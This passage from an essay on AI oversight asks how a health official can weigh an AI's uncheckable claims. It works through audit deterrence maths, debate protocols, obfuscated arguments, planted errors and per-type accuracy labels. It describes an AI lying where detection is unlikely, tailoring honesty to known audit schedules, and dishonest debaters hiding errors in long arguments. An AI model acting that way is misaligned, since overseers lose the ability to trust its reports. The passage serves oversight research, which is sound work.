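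Suppose a false claim gains the system *g* if nobody catches it and costs it *L* if someone does. If the chance of getting caught is *p*, the expected payoff from lying is (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL*. Lying does not pay when

*pL > (1 − p)g*

*Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020) derives the same condition for people who misreport facts about themselves to get a benefit, with the benefit set to 1.

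| Chance of getting caught | The loss must be more than |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 × the gain |
| 25% | 3 × the gain |
| 10% | 9 × the gain |
| 2% | 49 × the gain |
| 0% | No loss is large enough |

If the official sends one of the four genetic claims, chosen at random, to a geneticist who never misses an error, the chance of catching a false one is 25%, so a penalty of more than three times the gain from lying would deter it. The trial will settle both predictions next year, so the chance of catching a false one is close to 100%, but the penalty must still matter to the system or its developer by then. No penalty can deter lying in the claims about living brain cells, because the chance of catching a false one is zero.

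Imperfect checks lower the chance of getting caught. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 safeguards and notices 80% of the faults in those. The chance of catching any given fault is 32% in one audit and 69% over three. The same arithmetic would apply to a report with twenty claims. To deter a false claim at 32%, the loss from being caught would have to be more than 2.1 times the gain from going undetected. The theory is less complete for imperfect checks, and *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) lists noisy and partial verification among its open problems.

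The system can be told the odds of a check, but not which claims the overseer will check. In *Audit Games* (2013), a hospital watching for employees who misuse patient records benefits from committing in advance to a random inspection strategy and a level of punishment. But *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) points out that a random schedule creates no surprise if the auditor publishes it beforehand. A system that knew which genetic claim would go to the geneticist could be careful with only that claim.

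Large penalties can also weaken the incentive to check. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a solver that may give a bad answer and an auditor that must decide whether a check is worth the effort. In equilibrium, the auditor checks just often enough to make the solver indifferent between good and bad answers. Doubling the difference between the solver's reward for passing and its reward when caught therefore halves the rate of checking without making the solver behave better. Like people monitoring a reliable machine, the auditor has less reason to check a solver that seems reliable. An overseer could avoid this by committing to randomly check a fixed share of answers, however good the solver's record looks.

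Agarwal and colleagues instead tried adjusting both parties' rewards during training. A small model either wrote a program or declined, and a second model tried to write a test that would expose a bug. The share of tasks on which the first model submitted a wrong program fell from 62% to 29%, while it stayed near 60% under fixed rewards. On new tasks, the model trained with adjusted rewards also made fewer errors than models trained with the alternatives, partly because it declined much more often. The researchers ran each method once. Tests could check every program, so the experiment provides no evidence about claims that nobody checks.

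Random checks protect a conclusion best when it doesn't depend on any single claim. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies how an AI could prove the result of a long computation that relies on many human judgments, when the verifier can repeat only a few of them. The AI commits to its record of the judgments, and the verifier then spot-checks it. This works if the result would stay the same when a small share *ε* of the judgments is wrong. In the paper's most efficient version for such cases, the number of spot checks grows in proportion to 1/*ε*. If the result depends on every judgment, the verifier may have to check them all. If a recommendation to prescribe the heart drug depended on one claim about brain cells, random checks on the rest of the report would give it little protection.

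### Breaking a claim into steps

An overseer who can't check a claim may be able to check the argument for it one step at a time. The official would then judge the genetic claims on evidence about genetics instead of on the system's success with statistics.

Cross-examination can help stop the system from changing its story. In Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update*, an AI debater's opponent can question a copy of the debater saved when it made a statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the debate has since turned to, so it can't tailor its answer to that part. A dishonest debater must either commit to the details early, where the opponent can attack them, or risk contradicting itself. The official could recognise a contradiction about which patients the genetic study included, even without understanding the method.

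But Barnes and Christiano found a more serious problem, which they call *obfuscated arguments*, in debates between people. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that both sides know contains an error, but neither can find it. In their simplified example, both debaters know that a 617-digit number is not prime. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above it. At least one of these statements must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without solving a problem too hard for either of them. Splitting the ranges further only produces more statements, nearly all of them true.

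Checking a sample of steps can create the same kind of misleading record that step-checking was meant to replace. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one fatal error, an overseer who checks 20 steps at random has a 98% chance of missing the error. The clean checks are sound evidence that most steps are right, but the argument establishes its conclusion only if all of them are.

Barnes and Christiano could build less suspicious versions of the example with factors for every physics question they studied. The debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and would have an even chance of being true if it were wrong. Repeating this many times usually produces several false claims that sound reasonable, and a debater who can assume those can defend almost anything. Honest arguments looked fairly similar. Two of them had about 30 steps with less than half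 of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to favour the honest side.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a kind of debate that changes what the honest side has to do. One AI, the *prover*, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the *estimator*, doesn't have to find the error and only gives probabilities that the smaller claims are true. The prover then picks one of these claims and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach a question that a person can judge. If the prover named the right direction, its reward is larger the further off the estimate was.

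Suppose the prover offers ten supporting claims, one of which is false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true but say that they are not all true, so the conclusion fails. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, and the estimate for it is only 10 percentage points too low, so the prover earns little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can, on average, hold off a dishonest prover this way without vastly more computing power than the prover.

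The protocol achieves this safety by rejecting unstable arguments, even correct ones, since it can't tell them from obfuscated ones. An argument is *stable* if small changes in the probabilities of its supporting claims can't have a large effect on the conclusion, and an honest prover is sure of winning only with a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a number *ρ* such that, if each supporting claim has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most *ρε*. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works and the claim is that a majority do, *ρ* is 4, however many studies there are. If the conclusion needs all of 100 studies to be right, *ρ* is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each could be enough to make the conclusion false.

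Long arguments also require a lot of computation. An honest prover can count on a reward of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the depth of the debate. With *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 3, this minimum is 1/256, so the estimator must keep a dishonest prover's gains well below it. The proof's bound on the estimator's computation grows with the square of the precision it needs, so each further level multiplies the bound by at least 16. The definition of stability also had to be corrected in 2026, after an error in the first version of the main theorem.

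The results are theoretical, and they assume that an honest prover knows the answers to the smaller claims it offers. This kind of debate might settle the genetic claims for the official if they rest on many pieces of evidence and the debate ends in questions the official can judge. An argument about living brain cells would not help the official if it ended in a statement nobody can check.

### Planting known errors

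Planted errors can show how much harm the spread of trust does, though they can't stop it from spreading. Experts add claims they know to be false to the ones the overseer can't check. The overseer judges them all, and the experts then report how many of the planted claims the overseer accepted. For example, a geneticist might mix two false claims into the four genetic ones. Somebody has to remove the planted claims before the ministry acts on the report.

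Two planted errors are too few to assess one official, so the organisers would have to accumulate results over many reports. If officials accepted 10 of 50 planted errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 34%. To estimate leak, the organisers would also have to vary the record at random, for example by showing the results of the twelve checks to some officials and not others. They should also count the true claims that officials wrongly reject, because officials who expect planted errors may become suspicious of everything.

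Studies with known errors show that people can miss many of them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used reasoning problems chosen so that four of the ten AI answers each person saw were wrong. On visual puzzles, people who saw the AI's answer with its explanation found the right solution in 16% of the cases where the AI was wrong. Explanations helped more on verbal problems from a law school admission test, where people corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors and agreed with 89% of its right answers. The study didn't vary the AI's record, so it can't show how many of the missed errors were due to leak.

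Invented errors may be easier to catch than real ones. Zhang and colleagues told Sonnet 4.6 to defend a wrong answer to each of 198 science questions, and Haiku 4.5 accepted 6.1% of these answers. It accepted 9.1% when Sonnet was also told that its questioner was a smaller model, though that difference could be due to chance. In ordinary runs with the same questions, Haiku accepted 15% of Sonnet's own mistakes. That last figure comes from only 47 answers, but Kenton and colleagues also found that an adviser's real mistakes fooled judges more often than assigned ones. Experts should therefore plant mistakes that AI systems have actually made, as Cohen and colleagues did.

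No expert can plant a known error among claims that nobody can check. The official could learn how often people accept false claims about genetics, but would have to guess whether the rate is similar for claims about living brain cells.

### A separate accuracy figure for each type of claim

When a whole system has a single accuracy figure, people may be tempted to apply it to everything the system produces. An overseer could instead keep a separate figure for each type of claim, print it beside each claim of that type, and plainly label claims that have no figure. The heart-drug report would look like this.

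| Type of claim | Number in the report | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis and literature | 12 | 12 of 12 correct |
| Predictions about the trial | 2 | No figure until the trial ends |
| Genetic method | 4 | No figure, because no geneticist has checked these |
| Processes in living brain cells | 2 | No figure, because nobody can check these |

The labels need to be explicit because readers may assume that an unlabeled claim passed a check, as some people did with headlines that had no warning.

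None of the studies described here tested figures of this kind. Lu and Yin showed that people respond to a model's overall accuracy, but not always as much as they should. Cohen and colleagues told 27 people that an AI had been right about 76% of the time on visual puzzles. The participants were right 37% of the time before they saw its answer and 50% afterwards, so many evidently didn't follow it. In later experiments, showing people the AI's own probability for each possible answer didn't make them significantly more accurate than showing its answer alone, although on the visual puzzles they rated the probabilities as clearer than explanations. But those probabilities described single answers, not the AI's record on a type of claim.

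Showing that an error rate is below about 5% takes 60 checks with no errors for each type of claim, so a system that makes five types needs 300. Dividing claims into narrower types requires more checks in total, while broader types may hide important differences in reliability. Whoever sorts the claims can also strongly influence the result. If a developer filed the genetic claims under data analysis because they involve statistics, those claims would be credited with that category's perfect record.

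### The cost of blocking sound evidence

If a good record is partly sound evidence, blocking all trust transfer discards that evidence. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) illustrates what overseers might lose. In two experiments with 800 and 711 people, participants predicted whether couples would want a second date, then revised their predictions after seeing those of an AI that was more accurate than most people. Participants who learned the outcome after each prediction moved about 0.3 standard deviations further towards the AI's later predictions, and their accuracy improved modestly. Hiding the outcomes would have prevented that improvement. But the record and the new predictions concerned the same kind of question, where a record is most useful.

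To do the least harm, the health official should accept a claim when the odds that it is true are higher than the harm of accepting a false claim divided by the harm of rejecting a true one. The next table applies this rule to the three-type example after 20 correct checks.

| How the official uses the record | Confidence in an uncheckable claim | Accepts if a false acceptance is less than |
|---|---|---|
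| Ignores it | 75.5% | 3.1 times as harmful as a wrong rejection |
| Gives it the weight it deserves | 82.1% | 4.6 times as harmful |
| Applies it to every claim | 95% | 19 times as harmful |

Ignoring the record leads to a wrong decision only if a false acceptance is between 3.1 and 4.6 times as harmful as a wrong rejection. Applying the record to every claim leads to a wrong decision if a false acceptance is between 4.6 and 19 times as harmful. That range is much wider and includes more serious harms, so blocking all transfer is the safer mistake in this example.

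Blocking transfer becomes a mistake if the official has good reason to rule out a source that is reliable only where someone can check. The record then justifies 95% confidence, but an official who ignored it would stay at 82% and reject many claims that deserved acceptance. Random expert checks and separate accuracy figures provide evidence about whether the official is dealing with such a source, whereas hiding the record does not.

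To keep the record from influencing the first judgment, the official could also ask a colleague who hasn't seen it to write down a probability for each genetic claim. The official would then raise that probability by no more than the record justifies, which in the three-type example is 6.6 percentage points for a claim that starts at 75.5%. This still makes use of the record, but it requires an estimate of how likely the system is to be unreliable on claims the official can't check. If the geneticist finds an error in the one claim drawn at random, the official should consider the system less reliable on the other three, however well the twelve checks went.
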